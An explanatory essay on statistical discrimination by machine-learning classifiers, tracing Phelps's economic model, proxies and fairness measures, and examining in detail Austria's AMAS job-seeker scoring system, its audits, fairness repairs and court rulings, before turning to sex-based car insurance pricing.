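# Statistical discrimination by machine learning software, and when it wrongs people of a given age, sex, gender or nationality

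## What statistical discrimination is and how a classifier does it

Statistical discrimination means treating a person according to what is true, or what someone believes is true, of people who share some trait with that person. Examples are an insurer who charges a 19-year-old driver more than a 45-year-old, and an employer who will not train a young woman because women of her age, on average, leave more often to raise children. Economists worked out the theory in the early 1970s with employers in mind, but software now does much of the sorting. Job centres, insurers, banks, recruiters, advertising platforms, benefit offices and border authorities use classifiers, which are programs that learn from past records to put people into classes or give them scores. Classifiers always discriminate statistically, because they can class or score a new person only by how things turned out for other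 people who resembled them.

The dispute over such software is about when its sorting wrongs the people it disadvantages, particularly when it disadvantages them because of their age, sex, gender or nationality. A useful first question is whether the statistics are right. For example, a benefit office might check foreign claimants more often because it believes that they cheat more. Accurate figures would remove the reason for the extra checks if that belief is false, but if it is true, anyone who still objects needs a reason other than inaccuracy.

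### Two senses of "discriminate"

"Discrimination" comes from a Latin word meaning "a distinguishing", as *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) notes. The word keeps this neutral sense in phrases like "a discriminating palate", and programmers normally use it that way. *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, reserves the word for treating people worse because they belong to a legally protected class. Its footnote says that the neutral kind, telling cases apart by their observed features, "is generally the goal of machine learning".

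In its critical sense, discrimination requires disadvantage as well as different treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that different treatment is not enough because it is symmetrical. Under the Jim Crow laws, which segregated the American South, schools treated Black children differently from white children, and so they also treated white children differently from Black children. If discrimination were only different treatment, both groups would have been its victims.

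How far the disadvantage reaches also matters. The book chapter *Relative notions of fairness* describes a hypothetical employer who rejects left-handed applicants. This is arbitrary and probably foolish, but few people would consider it a social problem. If left-handed people were refused jobs, credit and housing wherever they applied, handedness would start to resemble sex or race, which whole societies have used to decide who gets what.

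IBM researchers have repeatedly combined the neutral and critical senses in one formulation. *Introducing AI Fairness 360*, IBM Research's announcement of a free toolkit for finding bias in models, says that machine learning is by its nature "always a form of statistical discrimination", and that this becomes objectionable when it gives certain "privileged groups" a systematic advantage over unprivileged ones. The team repeated the point about privileged groups for a tutorial at an O'Reilly conference. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) repeats the full formulation and adds the example of a lender, who may reasonably favour applicants with higher salaries but not those of a particular ethnic group.

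*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the technical paper on the toolkit, calls a group privileged if it has historically been at a systematic advantage. This definition gives a fairly clear answer for sex but not for age, since a 60-year-old who applies for a job and a 20-year-old who wants car insurance may both be at a disadvantage because of their age. A man whom an insurer charges more than a woman belongs to the historically advantaged sex, so the formulation, read strictly, does not cover his case. Under a law that protects both sexes, one could at least ask whether the higher price discriminates against him.

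"Systematic" is also ambiguous. Bellamy and colleagues define bias as systematic error, meaning error that consistently falls on the same side. But an advantage can be systematic without any error. If members of one group repay their loans less often, a lender with perfect records will consistently refuse them more often. IBM Research lists two sources of unwanted bias, prejudice in the records and too many or too few people from some group in them, and both make a model wrong. This formulation leaves open how to judge a model that is right. Piorkowski and colleagues go further, describing a fairness assessment as a check on whether a model treats one group worse although the groups do not differ in any way relevant to the use. The difficulty is then to decide which differences are relevant, and much of the moral and legal argument is about that.

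### Discrimination without dislike

In 1957 the economist Gary Becker explained discrimination in the labour market as a matter of taste, meaning that some employers dislike having members of a certain group around. *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) offered an explanation that doesn't require dislike. It opens with a traveller in a strange town who must choose between dinner at the hotel and dinner somewhere else. The traveller believes that hotel restaurants are usually worse, and investigating every restaurant would take too long, so the traveller makes it a rule to eat out. The rule is rational even though the hotel would sometimes have served the better meal.

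Phelps's employer is in the same position. If the employer believes that, on average, women are less qualified or leave sooner, and if finding out about each applicant costs too much, the employer uses sex as a stand-in for the information it has not collected. An employer who could learn everything about an applicant at no cost would not need the average.

Phelps thought the employer's belief could come from experience with the two groups, or from the general opinion that women and Black people grow up at a disadvantage because of other people's prejudice. An unprejudiced employer may therefore pass on the effects of prejudice elsewhere. Phelps did not excuse statistical discrimination, which he called "no less damaging to its victims for being statistical," and he did not claim to know how much discrimination was of this kind.

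Kenneth Arrow published a theory under the same name in 1973, and authors often cite it together with Phelps's. Fang and Moro distinguish the two in their 2010 survey of this literature, *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*. In Phelps's theory the groups differ from the start, either in their average or in how well employers can measure them, whereas in Arrow's the groups can start out identical and employers' beliefs are self-fulfilling. In Borjas and Goldberg's summary of Arrow's model, equally productive workers can end up with different wages when screening is costly and employers expect different things of different groups.

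*Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a Computing Community Consortium (CCC) report on a workshop of computer scientists, economists and lawyers, explains why the difference between statistical discrimination and discrimination by taste matters in practice. Competition reduces discrimination by taste, because employers who do not share the taste can hire good people whom the others turn away. Better information about individuals may reduce statistical discrimination, but the CCC found that nobody understands very well what policy can do about it without such information.

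Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, thought the theory could not also cover false beliefs. They argued that an employer who keeps underrating women will lose them to rivals who judge better, so in a competitive market the mistake should not last. This argument is reasonable for firms but much weaker for a benefit office or a border authority, which has no rival to profit from its mistakes.

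### Phelps's formula

Suppose an employer wants to know an applicant's true skill and has only a test score, which equals the true skill plus a random error. The employer also knows the average skill of the applicant's group. If skill and error both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = λ × score + (1 − λ) × group average

The weight λ (lambda) is the reliability of the score, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill:

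λ = variance of true skill ÷ (variance of true skill + variance of the error)

Aigner and Cain gave Phelps's model this form, but with a different Greek letter. λ is 1 when the test has no error, so the group average drops out, and 0 when the test is worthless, so everyone gets their group's average whatever they scored.

Suppose an applicant scores 120 and belongs to a group that averages 100. With λ = 0.8, the employer's estimate is 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 100 = 116. The employer takes off four points, reasoning that a score so far above the group's average is probably partly due to luck. If the same applicant came from a group that averages 90, the estimate would be 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 90 = 114. The two-point difference between applicants with the same test score comes entirely from other people's scores. A less reliable test gives the group average more weight, so with λ = 0.5 the estimates are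 110 and 105.

The arithmetic is the same whether the average of 90 is a fact or a misconception. If the group really averages 100, the estimate of 114 is wrong and should be 116. If it really averages 90, 114 is correct in the sense that people in that group who score 120 have an average true skill of 114. But someone in the group whose true skill is 120 will also get an estimate of about 114, six points too low, while an equally skilled person from the other group will get about 116. Aigner and Cain derived this as well. Although the estimate is right on average for people with a given score in a given group, it underrates the most skilled people, more so in the group with the lower average.

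Someone can also lose out when both groups have the same average, if the test measures their group less reliably. Suppose both groups average 100, but λ is 0.5 for that group and 0.8 for the other. A score of 120 then yields an estimate of 110 for a member of the first group and 116 for a member of the second. A test may measure one group less reliably because someone designed it with the other group in mind, as *A characterization of "Phelpsian" statistical discrimination* (2018) points out, or because of language barriers between employers and minorities, which Fang and Moro mention. Aigner and Cain give the example of the Scholastic Aptitude Test, which predicted the college grades of Black students less reliably than those of white students.

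Phelps had mainly considered the opposite case, in which Black applicants vary more in true promise, so a high score from one of them should be trusted more. He treated less reliable scores only as a "further case" at the end of the paper. Aigner and Cain found his main case implausible, and most later work builds on the case of less reliable scores.

An unreliable score helps people with low scores, though. Someone who scores 80 gets an estimate of 84 with λ = 0.8 and 90 with λ = 0.5. Over a whole group the gains and losses cancel, and if employers pay each worker the estimate, both groups earn the same on average. Aigner and Cain therefore denied that Phelps's model describes economic discrimination, by which they meant a difference in pay that a difference in productivity doesn't explain. They also doubted that such theories explain much of the discrimination in labour markets.

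The losses at the top and the gains at the bottom cancel only when pay rises gradually with estimated skill. Many decisions have only two results, such as an interview or no interview, and there the losses count for more. Suppose true skill in both groups averages 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and the employer interviews everyone whose estimate is 115 or higher. About 13% of the well-measured group get an interview, against about 8% of the badly measured one, because the less reliable score keeps estimates closer to the average and fewer of them reach 115. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) cites the general result that a rational selector who takes fewer than half of the candidates will take too few from the group with the noisier scores. In a model by Cornell and Welch (1996), described by Fang and Moro, the chance that the better-measured group takes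 every place approaches certainty as the number of candidates per place grows.

Two groups that begin with the same abilities can also come to differ in average skill. Fang and Moro describe a model by Lundberg and Startz (1983) in which workers decide how much to invest in their skills before they look for a job. An employer who gives a worker's test score little weight also gives little weight to what the worker has learnt, so the investment pays less. In the model, investment is proportional to λ, the reliability of the scores, so people whose scores have a reliability of 0.5 invest five-eighths as much as people whose scores have a reliability of 0.8.

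### How a classifier gets there from records

Phelps's employer has to bring a belief about the average to the decision, whereas a classifier works one out from data. Mahoney, Varshney and Hind (2020) explain how in *AI Fairness*, a short guide from IBM, using the example of a loan. The developer starts with past loans. Each has a label, which is the recorded outcome that the program must learn to predict (here, whether the borrower defaulted within three years), and inputs, such as the borrower's income, education and occupation. The program then searches for the mathematical function of the inputs that reproduces the labels with the smallest average error. It might find that people who earn more than $40,000 and owe less than $5,000 repay.

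A new applicant has inputs but no label. The program applies the function to the inputs and returns a score, which one can often read as the share of similar past borrowers who defaulted. Someone has to choose the threshold, the score at which the decision changes, based on how many bad loans the lender will accept to avoid turning away good customers.

The link to Phelps is closer than an analogy. Aigner and Cain observed that an employer could in principle estimate the formula by measuring how well workers did after hiring and running a regression, a standard method for fitting a line to data, on their test scores and their group. Regression is also one of the simplest kinds of machine learning. On enough records from two groups that average 100 and 90, with λ = 0.8 in both, the program would arrive at something very near this:

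estimate = 20 + 0.8 × score − 2 (if the person belongs to the second group)

For a score of 120, that gives 116 and 114, as before. The program found the two-point difference on its own, because using it reduces the program's average error. If the threshold is 115, this difference means that one of two applicants with the same test score passes and the other does not.

Classifiers in use may have hundreds of inputs and no single term for the group, but the same principle applies. Each input, or combination of inputs, groups the applicant with certain people from the past, and the less the applicant's own record reveals, the closer the score will be to what is usual for those people. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), a paper on what computer scientists can learn from political philosophy, suggests one could regard such decision-making as "generalisation on steroids".

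The program learns to predict the label, which may be a poor record of what the developer cares about. Mahoney and colleagues give the example of using arrests to measure crime. Police arrest more people where they patrol more, and not everyone they arrest is guilty, so a classifier that predicts arrests well may predict crime poorly. Mahoney and colleagues also warn of labels that reflect the prejudices of the people who assigned them, and of training data that include few people from a group, as when a recruiting tool has learnt mainly from data on white men.

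Labels of this kind make it harder to separate taste-based discrimination from statistical discrimination. If managers who did not like working with women made the hiring decisions in the records, the label "hired" is rarer among women, and a classifier trained on those decisions will score women lower. The classifier is using a real statistical pattern, but the pattern comes from the managers' dislike. A developer who tests the classifier on held-back records from the same firm will find it accurate, because those records contain decisions by the same managers.

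### Blind models and proxies

An obvious remedy is to withhold the characteristic. Phelps mentions in a footnote that the Boston Symphony Orchestra had candidates play behind an opaque screen. In software, a developer can build a blind model by removing sex, age or nationality from the inputs. Mahoney and colleagues report that this often fails to prevent unfair bias because other inputs are proxies, although many data scientists assume it is enough. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as age or sex, on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A proxy is an input that carries information about a protected characteristic and can stand in for it.

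In an invented example, a firm has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who applied for jobs. Its managers hired 30% of the men and 10% of the women. Of the applicants, 50 men and 400 women had at some time worked part-time. The managers ignored this and hired 15 of those men and 40 of those women, the same 30% and 10%. A developer now deletes the column for sex and trains a classifier on the remaining data.

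In the program's data, the managers hired 55 of the 450 applicants with part-time work, or 12%, and 345 of the 1,550 others, or 22%. Part-time work therefore predicts a lower chance of being hired, but only because most of the applicants who have it are women. Among applicants of the same sex, it made no difference. If the firm sets the threshold at 20%, the blind model turns away 40% of the women and 5% of the men.

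Withholding sex from the model narrows the gap here. A model given sex as an input would score every woman at 10% and every man at 30%, while the model without it gives women 18% and men 22% on average. But this model has only one, rather weak proxy for sex. With job titles, career breaks, hobbies and first names among the inputs, a program can recover much more of the gap. Withholding sex also changes who is disadvantaged. Women who always worked full-time now score as well as most men, and 50 men face a disadvantage that the managers never imposed on them.

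Proxies for sex or race also arise when nobody is trying to predict either. Postcode stood in for race when Amazon introduced same-day delivery in postcodes where many of its paying Prime members lived, a case Mahoney and colleagues recount. A 2016 Bloomberg News analysis found that in six large American cities, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service.

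Some inputs that differ between the sexes matter in their own right. *Relative notions of fairness* gives the example of an employer who needs accountants and may ask for an accounting credential, even if men hold it more often. To tell such an input from a stand-in for sex, one can check whether it still predicts the outcome among men alone and among women alone. In the invented firm, part-time work would have failed that test. The test requires a record of each person's sex, which the developer of a blind model may have discarded.

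### Counting who gets flagged

Judging a classifier requires counting its results, and the same results produce very different percentages depending on which total they are divided by. For example, if 100 of 1,000 insurance claims are fraudulent, a classifier might flag 120 of the 1,000 for investigation, 60 of them correctly.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 120 |
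| Not flagged | 40 | 840 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. It takes the place of the group average in Phelps's model. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) adapts the hiring model in this way, with workers who are either qualified or not and a different share of qualified people in each group. The selection rate is the share of a group that the classifier selects or flags, here 120 in 1,000, or 12%.

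The other three measures concern mistakes. The hit rate, also called precision, is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, 60 of 120, or 50%. The detection rate, also called the true positive rate, is the share of fraudulent claims that the classifier flags, 60 of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the classifier flags, 60 of 900, or 6.7%.

The last figure is easily confused with the hit rate. The insurer can truthfully say that it investigates fewer than 7% of its honest customers even though, as a critic could point out, half of the people it investigates have done nothing wrong. Overall accuracy is less useful than either figure, because the classifier gets 900 of the 1,000 claims right and a program that never flagged anyone would do the same.

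A lower threshold would catch more fraud but also flag more honest people. Reducing one kind of error often increases the other, as the CCC remarks, and the designer's choices determine the balance between them. Which error matters more to the people concerned depends on what happens to those who are flagged. A fraud check harms the honest people it flags, while a classifier that picks people for job interviews harms the qualified applicants it misses.

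Comparing the measures between men and women, the young and the old, or citizens and foreigners raises questions of discrimination. In the invented firm, 60% of women and 95% of men pass the blind model, a ratio of 0.63, which is below the four-fifths that American hiring guidelines use as a warning sign. Bellamy and colleagues include more than 71 bias measures in their toolkit and hold that none is best for every purpose. The measures can also conflict. RBC Borealis notes that equal selection rates may bring unequal detection and false positive rates where base rates differ.

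Lawyers also distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and is close to disparate treatment in American law. Indirect discrimination is a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification, and is close to disparate impact. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* gives the example of a club that accepts only a driving licence as proof of identity, which excludes people whose sight is too poor to drive.

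*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) lists statistical discrimination as a further type alongside direct and indirect discrimination, which is a little misleading because a classifier can combine it with either. The regression that deducts two points for membership of a group discriminates statistically and uses the characteristic openly, as in direct discrimination. The blind model that marks down part-time work also discriminates statistically, but its rule doesn't mention sex, and whether that counts as indirect discrimination depends on how the firm can justify the rule. If a firm chose first names as an input in order to keep women out, its rule would also look neutral, but according to *Relative notions of fairness*, this is morally no different from using sex itself.

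## Austria's scores for job seekers: sex, age and citizenship as inputs

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), planned to use a classifier called AMAS (Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem, "labour market opportunities assistance system") to sort people who registered as unemployed by their chance of finding work. AMAS openly used their sex, age and citizenship as inputs. Advisers began a pilot at the end of 2018. The service meant to use AMAS nationwide from 2021, but the Austrian data protection authority banned it in August 2020. The developers published one of the model's equations, so researchers can still examine it.

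Unemployment in Austria rose from 5.9% in 2008 to 9.1% in 2015, according to *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System*, an internal presentation by Marte-Huainigg (2020). The public employment service was short of money for courses and subsidies, and thought it was achieving less and less with what it had (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool*, an evaluation from the research institute WIFO). It hired a Viennese firm, Synthesis Forschung, to predict who would find a job. AlgorithmWatch's *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* puts the cost of the statistical analysis at €240,000.

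### What AMAS predicted

AMAS predicted whether a person would meet each of two criteria. The short-term criterion was at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the seven months after registering, and the long-term criterion was at least 180 days of work in 24 months. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018) set a threshold for each in the developers' documentation, *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*. People with more than a 66% chance of meeting the short-term criterion went into a high-chance group, people with less than a 25% chance of meeting the long-term criterion went into a low-chance group, and everyone else went into a medium group.

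The model used thirteen characteristics. Six were personal: sex, age, citizenship, education, health impairments and care duties. Five described the person's working life: occupation and, for the previous four years, days worked, the number of spells of registered unemployment, the length of those spells, and participation in the service's programmes. The other two were how long the person had currently been out of work and the state of the regional labour market. The categories were coarse, with only three age bands, for example, and every occupation classed as either production or services.

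For people who had just registered and had complete records, these categories could combine in 81,000 ways. AMAS estimated a new client's chance of meeting the criterion as the share of past clients with the same combination who had met it, so two people with the same combination always got the same score. If too few past clients shared a combination, the program left out one characteristic after another until it had enough.

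The number of combinations would have been 108,000 if both sexes could have had care duties, but AMAS counted care duties for women only.

The model had separate versions for young people, recent immigrants and people with gaps in their records. Gaps can come from a break to raise children, so the choice of version could carry some information about sex. Fixed rules also put anyone who already had a job offer in the high group. People under 18 went into the medium group, and so did people aged 18 to 24 whose scores would have put them in the low group, because Austria guaranteed training to young people.

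The service wanted to spend most on the medium group, which would get the most intensive counselling and keep access to every programme. It assumed that people in the high group would find work anyway, so it planned to give them no wage subsidies, no publicly created jobs and hardly any training. People in the low group could get counselling from an outside organisation, aimed first at stabilising their lives. Eppel and colleagues know of no other country that has concentrated on the medium group. Employment services elsewhere have mostly used such scores to find the people at greatest risk of long-term unemployment and help them early.

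Accounts differ on how much support the low group would have lost. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) write in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that the group would get no support measures from the service itself. But according to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the group would have kept access to 90–95% of the measures and lost only expensive specialised training.

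### Two applicants compared

Holl and colleagues also published a logistic regression, a formula that roughly reproduces the table of combinations for the short-term criterion. It starts from a constant and adds or subtracts a number for each characteristic. The sum is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance divided by one minus the chance, and it converts back into a chance like this:

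chance = e^sum ÷ (1 + e^sum)

The constant is 0.10, which gives a score of 52%. This is the score of an Austrian man under 30 who has no more than compulsory schooling and no health impairment, lives in a favourable region, and has worked in services for most of the past four years without registering as unemployed in that time. One earlier, short spell of unemployment adds 0.65, perhaps because it shows that the person found work again. The table compares a man who has had such a spell with a woman aged 50 or over from outside the EU whose other entries are the same.

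| | Austrian man under 30 | Non-EU woman, 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One earlier spell of unemployment | +0.65 | +0.65 |
| Sex | 0 | −0.14 |
| Age | 0 | −0.70 |
| Citizenship | 0 | −0.05 |
| Sum (log-odds) | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| Chance | 68% | 47% |

Most of the difference comes from age. If the man were 50 but otherwise the same, his score would be 51%. If only his citizenship changed, his score would be 67% as a non-EU citizen and 71% as a citizen of another EU country, which is higher than an Austrian's.

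Changing only his sex would lower the score to 65%, just under the threshold. A young Austrian woman with his record would therefore go into the medium group, where she could still apply for every course and subsidy. He goes into the high group, where he could not apply for all of them.

Public criticism of AMAS focused on the −0.14 for women, but under the planned allocation a lower score often brought more support. It did harm only if it pushed someone into the low group. Among people with complete records who had just registered, AMAS put 39% of men and 21% of women in the high group, and 3% of men and 5% of women in the low group. The other 58% of men and 74% of women were in the medium group, where most of the support was. The published equation covers only the short-term criterion, so it cannot show how much their sex contributed to women's larger share in the low group.

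Care duties took off a further 0.15, but only for women. The young woman's score would therefore fall from 65% to 61% if she had a child to look after.

### The service's defence

Johannes Kopf, the head of the service, justified the rule on care duties by pointing to data in which such duties hardly affected men's job prospects. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, report this and the service's more general defence, that AMAS captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. On this view, employers treat women, older people and foreigners differently, and a model that left this out would give them scores that were too high.

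Kopf may well have been right about fathers on average, but a father raising his children alone would be scored like men in general, many of whom have someone else to collect their children from school.

Allhutter and colleagues reject the claim that the model was neutral. They argue that it approximates the labour market using data, characteristics and methods that people chose, and that it treats unemployment as a matter of personal traits while leaving out the wider economy. This is a fair criticism of the inputs, but it does not show that the scores were wrong. The developers' own check gives the service some support. Among people with complete records, 80% of both men and women in the high group found work, and the predictions for the low group were right for 85% of men and 84% of women. On these figures, the predictions for each of these groups were about equally reliable for both sexes.

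The service's other defence was that advisers made the final decision. The labour ministry's brochure *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (BMASGK, 2019) says the model only proposes how to group clients. Advisers were supposed to consider what the thirteen characteristics left out, such as motivation, debts and housing problems.

### An audit of young job seekers in Vienna

The developers checked the model on people with four years of complete records, whereas Achterhold and colleagues tested the version for young adults. They rebuilt the model from its published coefficients and had data on 678 people under 25 who registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014. They kept 30% of the records, about 200 people, for testing. Nobody in this age group could be placed in the low group, so the score decided only whether a person went into the medium group, with support, or the high group, without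 it.

In the young adults' model, being female adds 0.20, whereas in the main model it subtracts 0.14. (Achterhold and colleagues give base-10 logarithms, so only the signs can be compared.) Care duties subtract 1.05, again only for women. A young woman without children thus scores higher than a young man with the same record, but a young mother scores much lower than a young father.

The model's accuracy on the test records was 67%. About 66% of the young people in the data did not find work by the short-term criterion, so a program that predicted failure for everyone would have done about as well. The hit rate was 50%, well below the 73% in the developers' documentation for this version. Half of the people whom AMAS would have left without support did not find work and could have used the help. The detection rate was 15%, so 85% of those who found work would have been eligible for support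 they arguably did not need.

In the test records, women found work more often than men, about 39% against 30%. The model exaggerated this difference of 9 percentage points to 19. The figures that Achterhold and colleagues report imply that it placed roughly 21% of the women, but fewer than 2% of the men, in the group without support. The false positive rate, here the share of people who found no work whom the model would have left without support, was also 19 points higher for women. Since the rate for both sexes together was only 7%, nearly everyone whom the model wrongly left without support must have been a woman.

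The high threshold is probably part of the reason. Few young people scored above 66%, and when only the highest scores count, a modest bonus for one sex can decide most of the cases.

The label may also have contributed, because three months' work is enough to meet its criterion. Achterhold and colleagues suggest that young women might take more short-term jobs. If so, the model would have counted some women as safely employed even though they were soon looking for work again.

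These percentages are based on few people. If the model put a little under 10% of some 200 test cases in the high group, the group had about 20 people, and one or two more men would have changed the ratio between the sexes considerably. Advisers had also been helping many of these job seekers, and Achterhold and colleagues had to take information on care duties and health impairments from survey answers. The audit is therefore weak evidence of the size of the gap in Austria as a whole. The direction of the gap is more secure, because a new logistic regression trained on the same young people exaggerated women's advantage even more.

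### Two attempts to repair the model

Achterhold and colleagues then tried several methods for reducing the gap. Two of them show that the stage of intervention matters a lot.

Reweighing changes how much each record counts before training begins. Women made up 40.3% of the training records, and 34.0% of all the people in them found work. If the two facts were unrelated, women who found work would make up 40.3% × 34.0% = 13.7% of the records. They actually made up 16.2%, so each of them gets a weight of 13.7 ÷ 16.2, or about 0.85. Men who found work get a weight of 1.15, women who did not find work 1.10, and men who did not 0.94. In the weighted records both sexes find work equally often, so a model trained on them gains less from using sex or its proxies.

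This method requires the original training data, which the researchers did not have for AMAS, so they applied it to their own regression.

Equalized-odds postprocessing changes the decisions but not the model's scores. It sets a different threshold for each sex so that women and men have the same detection rate and false positive rate. This needs no retraining, so the researchers could also apply it to AMAS.

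| Model | Accuracy | Hit rate | Detection rate | False positive rate | Women's selection rate minus men's | Women's false positive rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 0.67 | 50% | 15% | 7% | 19 points | 19 points |
| AMAS, equalized odds | 0.64 | 38% | 13% | 11% | 2 points | 4 points |
| New regression | 0.69 | 55% | 31% | 13% | 30 points | 23 points |
| New regression, reweighed | 0.66 | 48% | 22% | 11% | 10 points | 9 points |
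| New regression, equalized odds | 0.65 | 45% | 28% | 17% | 3 points | 3 points |

Reweighing reduced the gap in selection rates from 30 points to 10, but it also lowered accuracy by three points. The method deliberately makes the records untrue, since women in them did find work more often. Yet the gap of 10 points is much closer to the real gap of 9 than the gap from the regression trained on the true records.

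Equalized-odds postprocessing removed most of the difference in AMAS's errors between women and men, but it also raised the overall false positive rate from 7% to 11%. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the rate fell from about 19% to 14% among women and rose from almost nothing to about 10% among men, so much of the new equality came from leaving more men without the support they needed.

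Achterhold and colleagues call the loss of performance tolerable, which is true of accuracy. But accuracy counts giving a course to someone who would have found a job anyway the same as refusing one to someone who would not. The second error matters more to job seekers, and it became more common. The hit rate also fell to 38%, compared with about a third if people had been chosen at random.

Reweighing uses each person's sex during training, and postprocessing uses it at the time of decision. A developer who had deleted the sex column from the data to make the model blind to sex could not apply either method.

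### Predicting an outcome and predicting the benefit of help

Suppose that someone had removed all these errors. AMAS would then have told the service correctly who was likely to find work, but the service wanted to know where its money would do the most good. That depends on a difference between two chances:

benefit of help = chance of working with help − chance of working without it

A person with a 20% chance of finding work may gain a lot from a course or nothing at all, and an adviser cannot tell which from the score. AMAS also did not properly estimate people's chances of finding work without help. Achterhold and colleagues point out that it was trained on data about past clients, some of whom advisers had sent on courses or placed in subsidised jobs, so its scores combine the outcomes of people who had help and people who did not.

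The planned allocation relied on the assumption that people in the low group were too far from the labour market to benefit much. To test this, Eppel and colleagues approximated AMAS with their own regressions and sorted people who were unemployed between 2014 and 2017 into the three groups. They used thresholds of 55% and 30% because these reproduced the service's groups better. Advisers in those years had never seen a score, so the scores could not have influenced who got help. The researchers matched each programme participant with up to four non-participants who had similar personal circumstances and work histories, then compared how many participants and non-participants had unsubsidised jobs three years later.

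| Programme | Gain in the medium group | Gain in the low group |
|---|---|---|
| Training commissioned by the service | 4.5 points | 2.3 points |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 5.7 points | 6.5 points |
| Jobs created in public and non-profit organisations | 4.4 points | 5.6 points |
| Wage subsidies to private employers | 18.3 points | 23.9 points |

The created jobs helped the low group, whose prospects were worse, more than the medium group. Three years on, 24.0% of participants from the low group had unsubsidised work, compared with 18.4% of similar people who had not taken part, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. In the medium group, the figures were 43.1% and 38.7%, a difference of 4.4 points. Allocating money by participants' employment rates alone would therefore favour the wrong group.

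The estimated gains from wage subsidies are probably too large, because some employers would have hired the same people without a subsidy. Eppel and colleagues therefore also compared subsidised workers with people who started an unsubsidised job in the same month. The gain was then 1.0 point in the medium group and zero in the low group. The true gain should lie between the two estimates. At the midpoint, it is still larger in the low group, at about 12 points compared with 10 in the medium group. The researchers argue that employers are less likely to hire people with poor prospects without a subsidy, which would widen this difference.

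Only the results for commissioned training support the service's plan, and even there the low group's gain is slightly larger relative to the share who would have worked anyway. The service intended to offer the low group cheaper counselling in place of these programmes. The study measures jobs but not the cost per job, so it doesn't show whether counselling would have worked as well for the money. It does refute the service's assumption that programmes generally achieve less for people with low chances of finding work.

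The finding matters most for older people. The low group in the simulation contained many older people, people in poor health and people with little education, and almost two-thirds of its members had been unemployed for a long time. In the published equation, being 50 or over lowers the log-odds by 0.70, five times as much as being a woman does. The score may have described older people's prospects correctly, but under the planned allocation some of them would still have lost access to programmes from which they stood to gain more than the people who kept access.

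### The ban and the court ruling

The legal dispute was about data protection. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, recounts the data protection authority's grounds for the 2020 ban. The authority found no suitable legal basis for the data processing. It also held that AMAS made automated decisions about individuals, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. It conceded that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but objected that these did not bind the service, that nobody could check compliance with them, and that an adviser might in some cases rely on the score alone.

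The AMS had been confident of its legal position. In a script it prepared for its advisers, the reply to a client who wants the score deleted is that the law regulates exactly which data the AMS may process.

The Federal Administrative Court ruled for the service in December 2020, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned the ruling in December 2023. Earlier that month, the European Court of Justice had held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the score is decisive for what someone else then does. The Austrian courts now had to establish how much AMAS would have determined what advisers did.

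On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban. PPC Land reports that the court found that advisers interviewed every client before assessing their chances, could see an explanation of the score, and could, and even had to, depart from it when they disagreed. The software could not overwrite their corrections. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a computer's recommendation, but the court saw no sign that advisers would do so here.

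Eppel and colleagues describe a similar result from a large field experiment in Swiss employment offices, where access to a statistical support system made no significant difference to what advisers did. If Austrian advisers had reacted the same way, AMAS would have done little harm or good.

The ruling does not settle whether the service could justify sorting people by sex, age or citizenship, because the case depended on who made the decision. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) takes the ruling as support for continued use under human oversight. However, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the ban had already forced the service to delete all the data and everything it had developed, losing nearly all of an investment of about €2.5 million. Kopf welcomed the judgment but ruled out a revival,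 saying that too much time had passed and that today one would probably use AI in place of the old regressions.

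## Car insurance: sex banned from the price, birthplace still in it

The Austrian courts never decided whether a public body may score people by sex. In the two leading cases elsewhere, courts ruled that pension and insurance schemes may not charge men and women differently, even though the statistics were sound. Car insurers in the European Union have had to leave sex out of their prices since December 2012. Italian regulators have also asked insurers to leave out birthplace, and two audits suggest that several have not.

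### The argument for pricing by sex

An insurer tries to charge each customer what it expects to pay out for people like that customer, plus its costs. Young men have more accidents than young women, and more severe ones, so a price based on expected claims is higher for them. *Gender-Neutral Pricing and Statistical Discrimination* (Demirci, 2022) describes this with a version of Phelps's formula that replaces the test score with the driver's accident record. A 19-year-old has almost no record, so the formula gives most of the weight to the group average. Records grow with experience, and in the United States the price gap between young men and young women disappears among experienced drivers.

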